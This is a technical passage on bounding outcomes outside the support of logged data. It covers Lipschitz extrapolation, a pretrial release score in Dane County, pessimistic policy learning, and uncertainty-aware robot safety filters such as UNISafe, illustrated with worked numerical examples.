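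An invented example shows how such an analysis could overturn a finding. Suppose that 20 per cent of claimants have no comparable treated cases, that the nearest ones are on average 2 units away, and that filling in the missing outcomes from those neighbours gives an effect of −0.2 for everyone. Ignoring chance, the bounds extend 0.2 × 2 × L = 0.4L on either side, so they reach zero at L = 0.5. That is about one and a half times 0.32, the 95th percentile of the rate at which outcomes change inside the covered region. If the nearest treated cases were 4 units away, the bounds would reach zero at L = 0.25. Because that is below 0.32, the data couldn't support even the claim that the programme shortened unemployment.

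The length of these intervals depends only on L, the noise level and who received which treatment, not on the outcomes. Researchers can therefore calculate it before they collect more data and use it to decide where to collect them. In the simulation with gaps in the middle and at the ends, the expected length was 0.096 after filling the middle and 0.021 after filling the ends, with L = 4.28. Filling the ends helped more because points there have data on only one side, while points in the middle have data on both. The propensity scores alone would have slightly favored filling the middle, since they were 0.03 in the end gaps left after filling the middle and 0.01 in the middle gap left after filling the ends.

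### A certificate for higher speeds

The same arithmetic gives a safety monitor something to say about states just outside its log. Suppose the bread van has often driven a certain bend at speeds of up to 50 km/h, and a violation means leaving the lane. At 50 km/h the risk of a violation is 0.02 per pass, and the engineers assume that it can rise by at most 0.01 for each additional km/h. At a speed that is k km/h beyond the edge of the data,

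risk ≤ 0.02 + 0.01 × k.

| Speed | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 52 km/h | 0 | 0.04 |
| 58 km/h | 0 | 0.10 |
| 70 km/h | 0 | 0.22 |
| 148 km/h | 0 | 1.00 |

If the company tolerates a risk of 0.10, the monitor can approve speeds of up to 58 km/h, 8 km/h more than the demonstrator ever drove. It can't approve higher speeds, but the bound can still limit their risk, for example to 0.22 at 70 km/h. At 148 km/h, the upper bound reaches 1 and the result is no better than Manski's. If the risk could rise twice as fast, the approved margin would shrink to 4 km/h and the bound would be uninformative from 99 km/h.

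The starting value of 0.02 also needs justification, because a demonstrator who always stays in the lane doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If the risk were 0.02, the chance of 150 independent passes without a violation would be 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent. So after 150 clean passes at close to 50 km/h, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk at that speed is at most 0.02. With 30 clean passes, they could say only that it is below about 0.10, and the monitor couldn't extrapolate at all.

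The lower bound in the table falls to zero after 2 km/h and stays there, so the monitor can never show that a higher speed is too dangerous. That would require a logged speed at which the risk was already above 0.10, and a careful demonstrator doesn't supply one. Smoothness bounds built on safe driving have the opposite limitation to Chou and colleagues' grid method, which could prove some unvisited cells forbidden but none of them safe.

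### Slopes inside and outside the data

Everything beyond 50 km/h depends on the assumed limit of 0.01, which we can only partly test against the log. Khan and colleagues note that the limit L must be at least as large as the steepest slope of the fitted outcome inside the covered region. That rules out values too small for the logged data, but the outcome may change much faster where there are no data. Ma and colleagues use a percentile of the slopes instead of the maximum because noise can make a few slopes misleadingly steep. Their limit can therefore be lower than the minimum that Khan and colleagues would accept.

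The researchers' value of 0.32 worked in the Pennsylvania data, but they could check it because they knew the true effect, which an ordinary analyst would not. Koo and colleagues make the same point about their own bounds, which use the assumption mainly to compare each uncovered value with its covered neighbour, the one comparison that cannot be checked against the data.

Even in simple physics, a limit estimated from a log can be wrong outside the log's range. The car with strong brakes needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. If the log contains speeds of up to 10 m/s, the stopping distance never grows by more than 1.25 metres for each additional metre per second. Extending this slope from 10 to 20 m/s gives a stopping distance of at most 6.25 + 12.5 = 18.75 metres, but the car actually needs 25. The example has no noise and the curve has no jumps, but the curve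 keeps getting steeper above 10 m/s, where the log has no data.

A second test by Khan and colleagues shows that a limit can also fail inside the covered region. They resampled 1,299 yeast records, each with eight measurements and one of four labels, and checked whether their fitted model satisfied various limits. With L = 2, the model satisfied the limit in every run with up to 4,000 sampled records, but in only 11 per cent of runs with 10,000. When the model violates the limit, no bounds exist, so the analyst at least notices the problem. With L = 5, the bounds always existed, and at 10,000 records they contained the true value, within a small tolerance, in 98.4 per cent of runs. But L = 5 allows the expected outcome to change from 0 to 1 when a single measurement differs by 0.2, so this choice is safe mostly because it assumes very little.

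In another dataset, the CHAMACOS cohort, Koo and colleagues reanalysed the link between pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers. Five of the seven pesticide classes had a correlation above 0.8 with another class, so a policy that reduces one class and leaves the others unchanged creates combinations that hardly anyone experienced. Methods that assume positivity suggested protective associations, but these did not hold once the analysis allowed the outcome to vary modestly outside the region with adequate data.

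The bound also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the van takes the bend 6 km/h faster than ever before, on a day 8 degrees colder than any in the log. If a degree counts as much as a kilometre per hour, the straight-line distance from the edge of the data is 10, and the bound on the risk is 0.12. If a degree counts half as much, the distance is about 7.2 and the bound is 0.092. The monitor refuses the manoeuvre under the first scale and approves it under the second, though the conditions are the same. If the coldest day in the log was at 3 degrees, neither scale is likely to be right, because ice forms below zero and the risk may then rise sharply.

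With many variables, most situations are far from one another, so the bounds become loose. Khan and colleagues point out that categorical variables cause a different problem, because the average outcome may differ greatly between categories. If the monitor records streets by name, Mill Lane and the street beside it differ in only one entry, so L would have to be very large to allow one to be open and the other closed.

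### Steps and margins

Mill Lane shows why a hard constraint doesn't fit the smoothness assumption. Let a label be 0 in permitted states and 1 in forbidden ones. At the boundary the label jumps from 0 to 1 over no distance, so no finite L is large enough. If a program assumes L = 0.5 per metre, every state less than two metres from a safe one must have a label below 1, which can only be 0. The program can repeat the argument from those states until it wrongly concludes that every place connected to the log is permitted, which would mean there is no constraint.

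The Yahoo example avoids this problem because the probability of a click can change gradually, even though the click itself is a yes-or-no event. The same is true of some violations. If a van plans to pass close to a tree, random steering errors determine whether it touches the tree, so the risk falls smoothly as the planned clearance grows. With normally distributed errors, the steepest slope is about 0.4 divided by their standard deviation. A standard deviation of half a metre gives a slope of 0.8 per metre, and one of ten centimetres gives 4 per metre. At the steeper slope, the 0.08 of additional risk that allowed 8 km/h on the bend would be used up after two centimetres. The more precisely a vehicle steers, the closer its risk comes to a step, and the less an engineer can extrapolate from it.

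The assumption works better with a measured margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. When a vehicle moves one metre, this distance changes by at most one metre, whatever the obstacle's shape, so the constant is exactly 1 by geometry and need not be estimated from slopes in the log. If the van once measured six metres of free space around it, every point within four metres of that position is at least two metres from any obstacle, even where no demonstrator has been. This holds as long as the sensor detected everything and nothing has moved since. The forest drone of Ross and colleagues did not meet the first condition, because its camera missed thin branches.

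For a moving car, the useful margin is the free distance that would remain after braking, d − v²/(2b). Its slope with respect to speed is v/b, which is at most 3.75 metres per metre per second for the car with strong brakes at speeds up to 30 m/s. An engineer can calculate this from the brakes and the top speed, without assuming that the fast part of the curve resembles the slow part. The calculation still depends on an accurate value of b, since a wet road that lowers b from 8 to 4 doubles the slope.

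Many of the rules inverse constraint learning is meant to recover have no such margin. A sensor can measure the distance to a tree but not to a road closure that exists only in a notice. If Mill Lane is closed, a van one metre into it breaks the rule as completely as one halfway down, and nothing the van could measure at the junction changes gradually as it enters.

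## Revising a pretrial release rule that never varied

Bounds on the possible effects of an untried action don't settle whether to try it, because the existing practice has drawbacks too. This problem arose in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges see a computed risk score when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked whether data on the score's use could support a better version of it. The score is a fixed function of the arrestee's record, so nobody in the data could have received a different score.

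The system, called the Public Safety Assessment, rates the risk that an arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. For violent crime it produces only a yes-or-no flag, based on these points:

| Fact in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Current violent offence, aged over 20 | 2 |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or under | 3 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
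| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One or two earlier violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 2 |

Four or more points trigger the flag. A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offence, with a pending charge and an earlier conviction for theft, has four points. The system then recommends cash bail and the strictest supervision. Without the pending charge, the same person would have three points and no flag.

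The data come from a field experiment with a single judge. In each of 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948. This created overlap between cases with and without the assessment shown, but it did not vary who was flagged. The positivity violation is structural for every record, because the rule always flags people with four points or more and never flags anyone else.

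A perfectly consistent demonstrator produces the same kind of data as a release rule that never varied. Foster and colleagues found that such a demonstrator is easier to copy than an inconsistent one, but a log of its choices can't show whether another choice would have been better. The county's data have an advantage over the bread driver's log because they record what happened after each decision.

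Inverse weighting again requires dividing by zero. If a programmer sets the undefined terms to zero, the calculation counts no good outcomes for untried options. The supplemental appendix shows that it then returns the old rule, as long as avoiding an offence is worth more than avoiding a flag.

### Choosing by the worst case

Ben-Michael and colleagues split the value of a proposed rule into two parts. The data give the outcome in cases where the new rule agrees with the old one. For cases where the rules disagree, the researchers consider every outcome model that fits the data and satisfies a stated restriction, such as a Lipschitz limit. They then choose the rule with the best worst-case result relative to the old rule.

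Suppose the old rule flags all 100 people in group B and none of the 100 people in group A. Four people in A and ten in B commit a new violent offence. Nobody knows how many would have done so if the rule had flagged A instead of B. The analyst assumes that, for the same flag status, the two groups' offence rates differ by at most ten percentage points. Group B would then commit between 0 and 14 offences without a flag, and group A would commit between 0 and 20 with one.

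Let each flag count as a loss of 1 and each offence as a loss of *u*. The table shows each rule's highest possible total loss for two values of *u*.

| Rule | Possible offences | Highest cost, *u* = 10 | Highest cost, *u* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only B (old rule) | 14 | 240 | 660 |
| Flag nobody | 4 to 18 | 180 | 720 |
| Flag everybody | 10 to 30 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Flag only A | 0 to 34 | 440 | 1,460 |

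When an offence is weighted ten times as heavily as a flag, the analyst should stop flagging group B, because the reduction in flags outweighs even the worst case of four additional offences. At forty times, those four offences could outweigh the reduction in flags, so the analyst should keep the old rule; the recommendation changes at *u* = 25.

Noise lowers this switching point. If a confidence interval for group A's offence rate runs from 1 to 7 per cent, group B might commit up to 17 offences without being flagged, and the old rule returns once *u* exceeds about 14. Relaxing the assumption also lowers the switching point. If we ignore noise but let the groups' rates differ by 20 points instead of ten, the old rule returns at about *u* = 7.

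The chosen rule is at least as good as the old one if the old rule is among the candidates and the true outcome model is among those considered. The data show what the old rule achieves, so its worst case is its actual result. The chosen rule's worst case is at least as good as that, because otherwise the analyst would have kept the old rule, and its actual result can't be worse than its own worst case. This guarantee covers only the costs that the policymaker chose to count, so an arrestee who weighs a flag differently may be worse off.

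With a finite sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and after an allowance for sampling error. Ben-Michael and colleagues mostly use a confidence level of 80 per cent. With this study's 1,891 cases, an offence cost of 7 and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the allowance, the allowance in their theorem is more than 3 per person. Flagging every arrestee would cost only 1 per person, so the theorem gives little protection in this experiment, although the allowance shrinks as samples grow.

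### When the flag changed

For the real data, the researchers first kept the points and varied only the threshold. They estimated the effect of showing the judge the assessment at each point total by comparing cases where the judge saw it with cases where the judge didn't. They then applied the Lipschitz limit to these effects, since effects often vary less from person to person than offence rates do.

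The limit is the largest change in the estimated effect between neighbouring point totals, multiplied by a safety factor *C*. Among people without a flag, the largest change was 1.6 percentage points. Among people with a flag, it was 43.3 percentage points, because the estimate jumped between totals of five and six. With *C* = 3, the effect without a flag may change by about 5 percentage points per step, which gives useful bounds for people the old rule flags. The effect with a flag may change by 130 percentage points per step, which is practically no restriction. The data could therefore support removing flags but not adding them.

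If a violent offence is weighted up to seven times as heavily as a flag, the worst-case rule raises the threshold from four to at least six, even with *C* = 10. A threshold of six would remove 95 per cent of the flags. Showing the assessment raised the use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points for arrestees who scored above four, but violent offences fell only among those who scored six.

When an offence counts for more, the result depends more on *C*. With *C* = 3, the threshold returns to four once an offence counts 13 times as much as a flag. How much an offence should count is a political question, which Ben-Michael and colleagues leave to policymakers and the affected communities. They cite a survey in which half the respondents rated being assaulted as bad as between five days and six months in detention. If every flag meant a month in detention, an offence would count between one-sixth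 and six times as much as a flag, which is within the range where the threshold changes. But a flag is only a recommendation to the judge and counts for less than a month in detention, so the right ratio may be higher.

The limit for people without a flag is the weak point, because the analysis derives it from arrestees with zero to three points and applies it to those with four to six. An effect that hardly changes among low-risk people might change quickly among high-risk people, just as the braking car's stopping distance grew faster above the speeds in its log. The result at *C* = 10 is reassuring because it allows changes ten times as large as any observed among people without a flag, but no data from this rule can show that ten is enough.

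The researchers also kept the threshold at four and looked for better point values, assuming that each fact in the record adds separately to the effect of the assessment. The resulting worst-case rule gives less weight to current violent offences and earlier violent convictions, and it returns to the old points when an offence counts as 14 times as bad as a flag. The appendix gives some inconclusive evidence against the assumption among flagged arrestees (p = 0.067). When the researchers allowed pairs of facts to interact, they found no safe change at any reasonable confidence level unless an offence counted as no worse than a flag. One reason is that some pairs always trigger the flag. For example, a current violent offence and three earlier violent convictions add up to at least four points, so the data contain nobody with both who was not flagged.

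### When the old rule stayed

The scores for missing court and for new crime have six levels each, and the analysis supported almost no changes to them. To estimate a separate effect for each fact at each level, the researchers would need people with each fact at all six levels. Such data can't exist because anyone with a fact that earns a point is already above the lowest level.

Sampling error was the obstacle to revising the overall choice between cash bail and release on a signature. The researchers could estimate the effect of recommending cash bail for some people with middling scores, but only three people in that group had both a new-crime score of 3 and a recommendation of cash bail. When the researchers ignored sampling error and gave violent offences a heavy weight, the method recommended cash bail for more of this group. When they made even a slight allowance for error, it returned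 to the existing recommendations.

The researchers also found too little support for changing the old rule when they counted the judge's bail decision, rather than the flag, as the harm. This is arguably the more relevant harm, since a flag matters mostly through its effect on what the judge does next. But the judge's response to a changed flag is also unknown, and with any allowance for sampling error, the combined uncertainty was too great to justify a change. The case for a higher threshold therefore depends on treating the flag itself as the harm.

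### Whether to fall back on existing behaviour

The main argument for keeping the old rule in doubtful cases is that its results are known, while a model's predictions for untried cases may be badly wrong. The appendix illustrates this with a simulation in which the old rule acted on people who scored 5 to 9 and left those who scored 0 to 4 alone. The researchers fitted a flexible five-parameter curve to the five observed points in each half, then extended each curve into the half where it had no data. The rule that looked best under these predictions did much worse on average than the old rule, while the worst-case method did better on average at every setting they tried.

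The objection is that the old rule never had to meet the standard its replacements must meet. In the two-group example with *u* = 40, suppose flags have no effect, so group B commits ten offences with or without them. Flagging nobody would then cost 560 instead of 660. The county would still keep its 100 useless flags, because it can't rule out 14 offences without them.

Suppose a neighbouring county has the same kinds of people and the same costs but has never flagged anyone. It has no data on flagged arrestees, so in the worst case flagging would make everyone offend. It therefore keeps its old rule too. The two counties follow opposite policies for group B, and both can cite the same safety principle. More years of data won't make their policies agree as long as neither rule varies.

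Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion has a "strong bias toward the status quo", and that a lack of evidence for change doesn't make the old rule desirable. They also show that, ignoring sampling error, the loss is at most *u* times the width of the range of possible offences in the cases where the old rule and the best rule disagree. If the best rule in the example is to flag nobody, that range is 14 offences wide, so at *u* = 40 the bound is 560. The actual loss could be at most 500, the combined harm from group B's flags and offences under the old rule. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow the range of possible offences.

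A different criterion, minimax regret, could reverse the decision. It selects the rule whose largest possible shortfall from the best rule in hindsight is smallest. For group B at *u* = 40, flagging gives a loss of 500, while not flagging gives a loss between 0 and 560. Flagging could therefore be worse by as much as 500, but not flagging could be worse by at most 60, so minimax regret removes the flags. It does so mainly because of the possibility that group B would commit no offences without flags, which is hardly plausible. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention a Bayesian alternative that gives unlikely models less weight, but the weights have to be supplied, and they can't be checked against data for untried cases either.

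A county can also limit the bias by recording where it kept the old rule only for lack of evidence. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) describes rules that may abstain for some types of people, who then receive a baseline treatment. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also studies rules that may abstain. With such a record, the county would know which flags its data supported and which it had inherited from the old rule, and it could test the inherited ones in its next experiment.

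### Pessimism when the data vary

Researchers in offline policy learning call a similar principle pessimism. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applies it to data in which decisions varied but some options were rare. Standard methods require every option to have some minimum probability for every kind of person. The paper shows that a learner can do well even if the data cover only the best policy and the learner doesn't know in advance which policy that is.

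An ordinary learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, which favours policies with noisy estimates. Suppose one well-covered policy has a known value of 0.50, and twenty poorly covered ones are each worth 0.40 but have estimates with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.10. The chance that at least one of the twenty looks better than the good policy is about 97 per cent. If the learner first subtracts three standard deviations from every estimate, the chance falls below one in a thousand.

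Let V(π) be the true value of a policy, V̂(π) its estimate, and R(π) a margin large enough that every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The pessimistic learner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest V̂ − R. For any other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − R(π) ≥ V(π) − 2R(π).

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound, and the outer steps hold because the errors stay within their margins. If π is the best policy, the learner loses at most twice that policy's margin, however large the margins of the bad policies are.

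The comparison also works with a policy that is nearly the best but much better covered. If the best policy is worth 0.60 with a margin of 0.20, it guarantees the learner only 0.20, while a policy worth 0.58 with a margin of 0.01 guarantees 0.56.

This result concerns single decisions. For sequences of decisions, according to Che's summary of the theory, coverage of one good policy is enough if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. It is not enough if the learner knows only that its class of functions can represent a single policy's values.

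In Dane County, pessimism of this kind can only select the old rule. It assigns a value of minus infinity to any policy that takes an action with zero probability in the data, and every other policy does. Ben-Michael and colleagues could consider other rules only because they made an assumption about untried cases. A learner has the same problem when its log comes from a consistent demonstrator. Pessimism works well if the demonstrated policy is also close to the best one for the new task, as it would be for another bread run to the same shop. But the demonstrated policy isn't close to the best one for the customer beyond Quarry Road, and a van using a pessimistic method would keep to streets that never reach that customer.

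Falling back on the demonstrator also requires having an action to copy. Dane County's formula gives an answer for every possible record, including records that no arrestee has ever had. The bread driver left no such formula. At the mouth of Mill Lane, the van can go straight on, as the driver did, but if it has already turned by mistake and is halfway down the lane, the log contains no action for it to copy.

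## Robot safety filters that treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A robot in a state its demonstrations don't cover has no action to copy, but it may find a way back if it has a model of how its surroundings respond. That model is least reliable where it has the least data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats any situation in which the model's predictions are uncertain as a failure that the robot must avoid, like a collision. Its system, UNISafe, classifies these situations as unsafe and takes over the controls, whereas a trimmed monitor would return no result.

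### A safety filter inside a learned model

UNISafe extends a filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The filter is meant to prevent failures that people easily recognise in a picture but struggle to describe in equations, such as a robot arm spilling an open bag of Skittles. If the arm pulls up the bottom of the bag too quickly, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none have fallen yet. Such states belong to the backward reachable tube of the spill, like the states in which the car can no longer stop before the tree.

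The filter starts from a world model, which has two parts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, gives a negative score to states in which a failure is visible. Reinforcement learning then looks for a value function V with

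V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), highest V(next z) that any action can reach }.

This is the value function from the braking example, with the classifier's score in place of the distance to the tree. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will reach from z if it always takes the safest action, and a negative value again means that it can't avoid a failure. The same training produces the fallback policy, which takes over whenever the filter predicts that a proposed action would lead to a state where V is too low.

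All this training uses sequences that the world model generates, so the robot can learn without more real spills or crashes. But Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly trained filter can provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data never show it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens as the car drives in, the car jumps out of the rectangle and reappears in a safe place. A value function trained on such sequences learns that the rectangle is harmless. The final predicted image looks ordinary, so the mistake is visible only in the impossible jump between two images.

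### Measuring disagreement

UNISafe evaluates transitions instead of states. Alongside the world model, Seo and colleagues train five or ten smaller networks on the same recorded transitions, each from different random starting weights. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve. These predictions tend to converge where data are plentiful, but can differ widely where data are missing. Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data.

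The networks may also predict a wide spread because the outcome really is random, and more data wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. To separate the two, UNISafe takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the networks' averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. For two networks that predict the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the formula in the paper reduces to

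u = −ln[ (1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2 ].

If the two means are one centimetre apart and both networks predict a scatter of one centimetre, u is 0.12. If they predict a scatter of 0.25 centimetres, the same gap gives a u of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

The filter then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. When u exceeds ε, the score is negative, as if the robot had crashed. Because V looks ahead, the robot also avoids states from which every action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

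In a first test, the forbidden region consisted of two strips along the edges of the map, and the data were 1,000 trips that never entered them. UNISafe correctly classified 93 per cent of the safe states and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar, without considering the action, missed 44 per cent of the unsafe states. This test suits the method because the region without data is nearly the same as the forbidden region.

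In another test, the unfamiliar region was different from the unsafe one. The car had to avoid a circle in the middle of the map. Leaving the map was harmless, but the data didn't cover the area outside it, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. Without that information, the filter would have treated leaving the map as a failure.

They also varied how many random trips they added to 1,000 careful ones. Some of the random trips entered the circle. Each score below is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the filter classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

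| Random trips added | Filter without the uncertainty rule | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With careful trips alone, which is the usual situation in constraint learning, the filter is useless without the uncertainty rule and fairly good with it. Ten random trips, about 1 per cent of the data, improve both filters considerably. With 500 random trips, the data contain enough failures for the ordinary filter to match UNISafe.

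### Blocks and Jenga

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. Most filters were trained on 3,000 recordings that included failures, but one was trained on 1,500 recordings of successes only.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not completed |
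|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only (Nakamura and colleagues) | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with random and epistemic uncertainty combined | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, and the arm completed the task more often than it did without a filter. The version that doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. The filter trained only on successes, which is the closest to learning from a rule-abiding demonstrator, prevented about a third of the failures. Unfamiliarity alone was therefore a much weaker warning for the arm than for the car on its simple map.

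UNISafe had a greater drawback with a different controller, trained to imitate 200 safe recordings. The filter cut failures from 44 to 15 per cent but raised unfinished attempts from 4 to 28 per cent.

In the Jenga test, a real robot arm had to pull a block from a tower and put it on top. The training data were 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 per cent with the older filter, although they had set the older filter to be more cautious to make the comparison fairer. UNISafe overrode 19 per cent of the actions. Every replayed attempt had originally failed, so these figures don't measure how often the filter would spoil a good one. A person playing with the filter on could tilt and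 pull blocks freely, but the paper gives no completion rate for those games.

If even the fallback action leads to a disagreement above the threshold, UNISafe stops the robot and waits for a person. In the Jenga test, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour and stopped when the scene looked very different. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for an arm beside a tower of blocks, but a car at 20 m/s has no equivalent, because braking is itself an action whose result the model has to predict.

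### What the threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to limit an error rate on new data of the same kind. For the block task, they held out 100 recorded trajectories. They scored each trajectory by the level of disagreement that 95 per cent of its steps stay below, then used the 96th smallest score as the threshold.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the 100 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of ranking among the lowest 96 is 96/101, or just over 95 per cent. So with a probability of at least 95 per cent, at least 95 per cent of the trajectory's steps will stay below the threshold. This guarantee doesn't assume that the networks are accurate or that their disagreement has any particular distribution. For Jenga, with 30 held-out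 trajectories, both percentages in the guarantee are 90 instead of 95.

Conformal prediction limits how often UNISafe flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, because the threshold is calculated only from familiar transitions. If a random number generator replaced the ensemble, conformal prediction would still find a threshold that about 95 per cent of familiar transitions stay below, and the guarantee would still hold. But about 95 per cent of unfamiliar transitions would also stay below the threshold, so UNISafe would miss them.

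The guarantee also doesn't mean that a flagged transition is probably unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues argue that a transition above the threshold can be reliably classified as unfamiliar, since such values are rare in familiar data. But the reliability of a flag also depends on how rare unfamiliar transitions are. If one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the filter flags it along with 5 per cent of the familiar ones, only about one flag in 51 is correct.

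Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the filter miss more unsafe states. Seo and colleagues considered a stricter calibration rule that requires every step of a familiar trajectory to stay below the threshold. A single noisy step in a held-out trajectory can then raise the threshold, and they report that the resulting thresholds let too many unfamiliar transitions through. When they raised the car's threshold by 0.3 from its calibrated value, the filter recognised 98 per cent of the safe states but only 43 per cent of the unsafe ones.

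*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal prediction to limit how often a safety filter misses hazards. The method needs recorded hazards for calibration, and a log of rule-abiding demonstrations contains none. Suppose a filter gives each action a danger score, and the engineer has 49 recorded hazards that weren't used to train it. If the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the 49, a new hazard from the same source has at most a 2 per cent chance of getting through. With fewer than 49, the method can't guarantee a miss rate that low.

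### A slippery zone that the ensemble missed

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a test in which the ensemble gives no warning. They trained a world model on 1,500 trips by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that raised the car's speed by half, so the car travelled farther in each step than the model predicted. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

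The networks' predictions agree because they all learned from the same trips on normal ground. Their inputs are the latent state and the action, and the car's positions, headings and steering commands in the slippery zone were all familiar, but the actions had different results there. If the state includes road grip, positivity fails, since no training trip was on a slippery surface. But a familiarity measure can detect such a gap only if the missing variable affects its inputs.

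Disagreement can also fade during a long prediction. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks, predicting 50 steps ahead without new observations. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The model's predictions had drifted back towards familiar situations. UNISafe has some protection against this because V keeps the lowest score along the whole sequence, so one flagged step is enough. That protection fails if the model drifts back through small errors that each stay below the threshold.

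How well disagreement tracks error seems to vary between models. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared the two in a simulated running robot. For one family of models, the rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from the usual policy and 0.03 when they were random, so disagreement gave almost no warning away from the training data, where a safety filter most depends on it. Tests on two other families mixed familiar and less familiar conditions and gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. An engineer would therefore have to measure the correlation for the model in use. Developers still rely on disagreement. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), for example, adopts UNISafe's uncertainty rule to train its filter.

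### Reacting to observed errors

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's prediction error at every step. The model predicts a latent state, and the encoder turns the new camera image into an observed latent state. The prediction error is the distance between the two. It rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter draws a ball around the next predicted state, making it larger when recent prediction errors are larger, and uses the lowest value of V inside the ball to decide when the fallback policy takes over. The fallback therefore takes over earlier when predictions are poor, and the filter behaves almost like the ordinary one when they are accurate. In the test, the car steered away from the obstacle in time.

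Cao and Bansal set the radius with an adaptive form of conformal prediction. They choose it so that a share 1 − a of past errors fall below it, and they adjust a after every step. In their experiments on robot arms, a starts at 0.2. It falls by 0.04 after an error larger than the radius, which tends to enlarge the ball, and rises by 0.01 after a smaller one. The two adjustments cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius. Over T steps, the share of such errors therefore differs from 20 per cent by at most 17/T, whatever the environment does.

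That result allows the radius to grow without limit, which could make the filter refuse everything. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at a value calibrated on held-out trajectories, but the cap weakens the guarantee. Their real arm makes 15 decisions per second. For a ten-second run with that arm's settings, the theorem implies a probability of at least 75 per cent that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56 per cent of the steps. For very long runs, the 56 per cent limit falls to 45 per cent.

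Even a much tighter bound of this kind would not rule out a collision, because it limits only an average over time, and all the large errors could occur in the second before impact. The bound also covers prediction errors, not accidents, so it doesn't help if V itself is wrong. It also assumes that the new run resembles the held-out ones, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes, because the held-out data may not include its recovery movements. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this last problem and say their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

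*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, another filter that adjusts its caution as the robot moves. Cao and Bansal's implementation compares the value function with an updated estimate that relies on the same value function. On the slippery ground, this discrepancy stayed at zero for several steps and the car crashed. Both estimates came from the same wrong model, so they could match even when they were wrong about the road.

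Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With no deliberate disturbance, their method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they changed the length of the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. UNISafe's score kept crossing the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate under these disturbances and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, though it also left more attempts unfinished than before.

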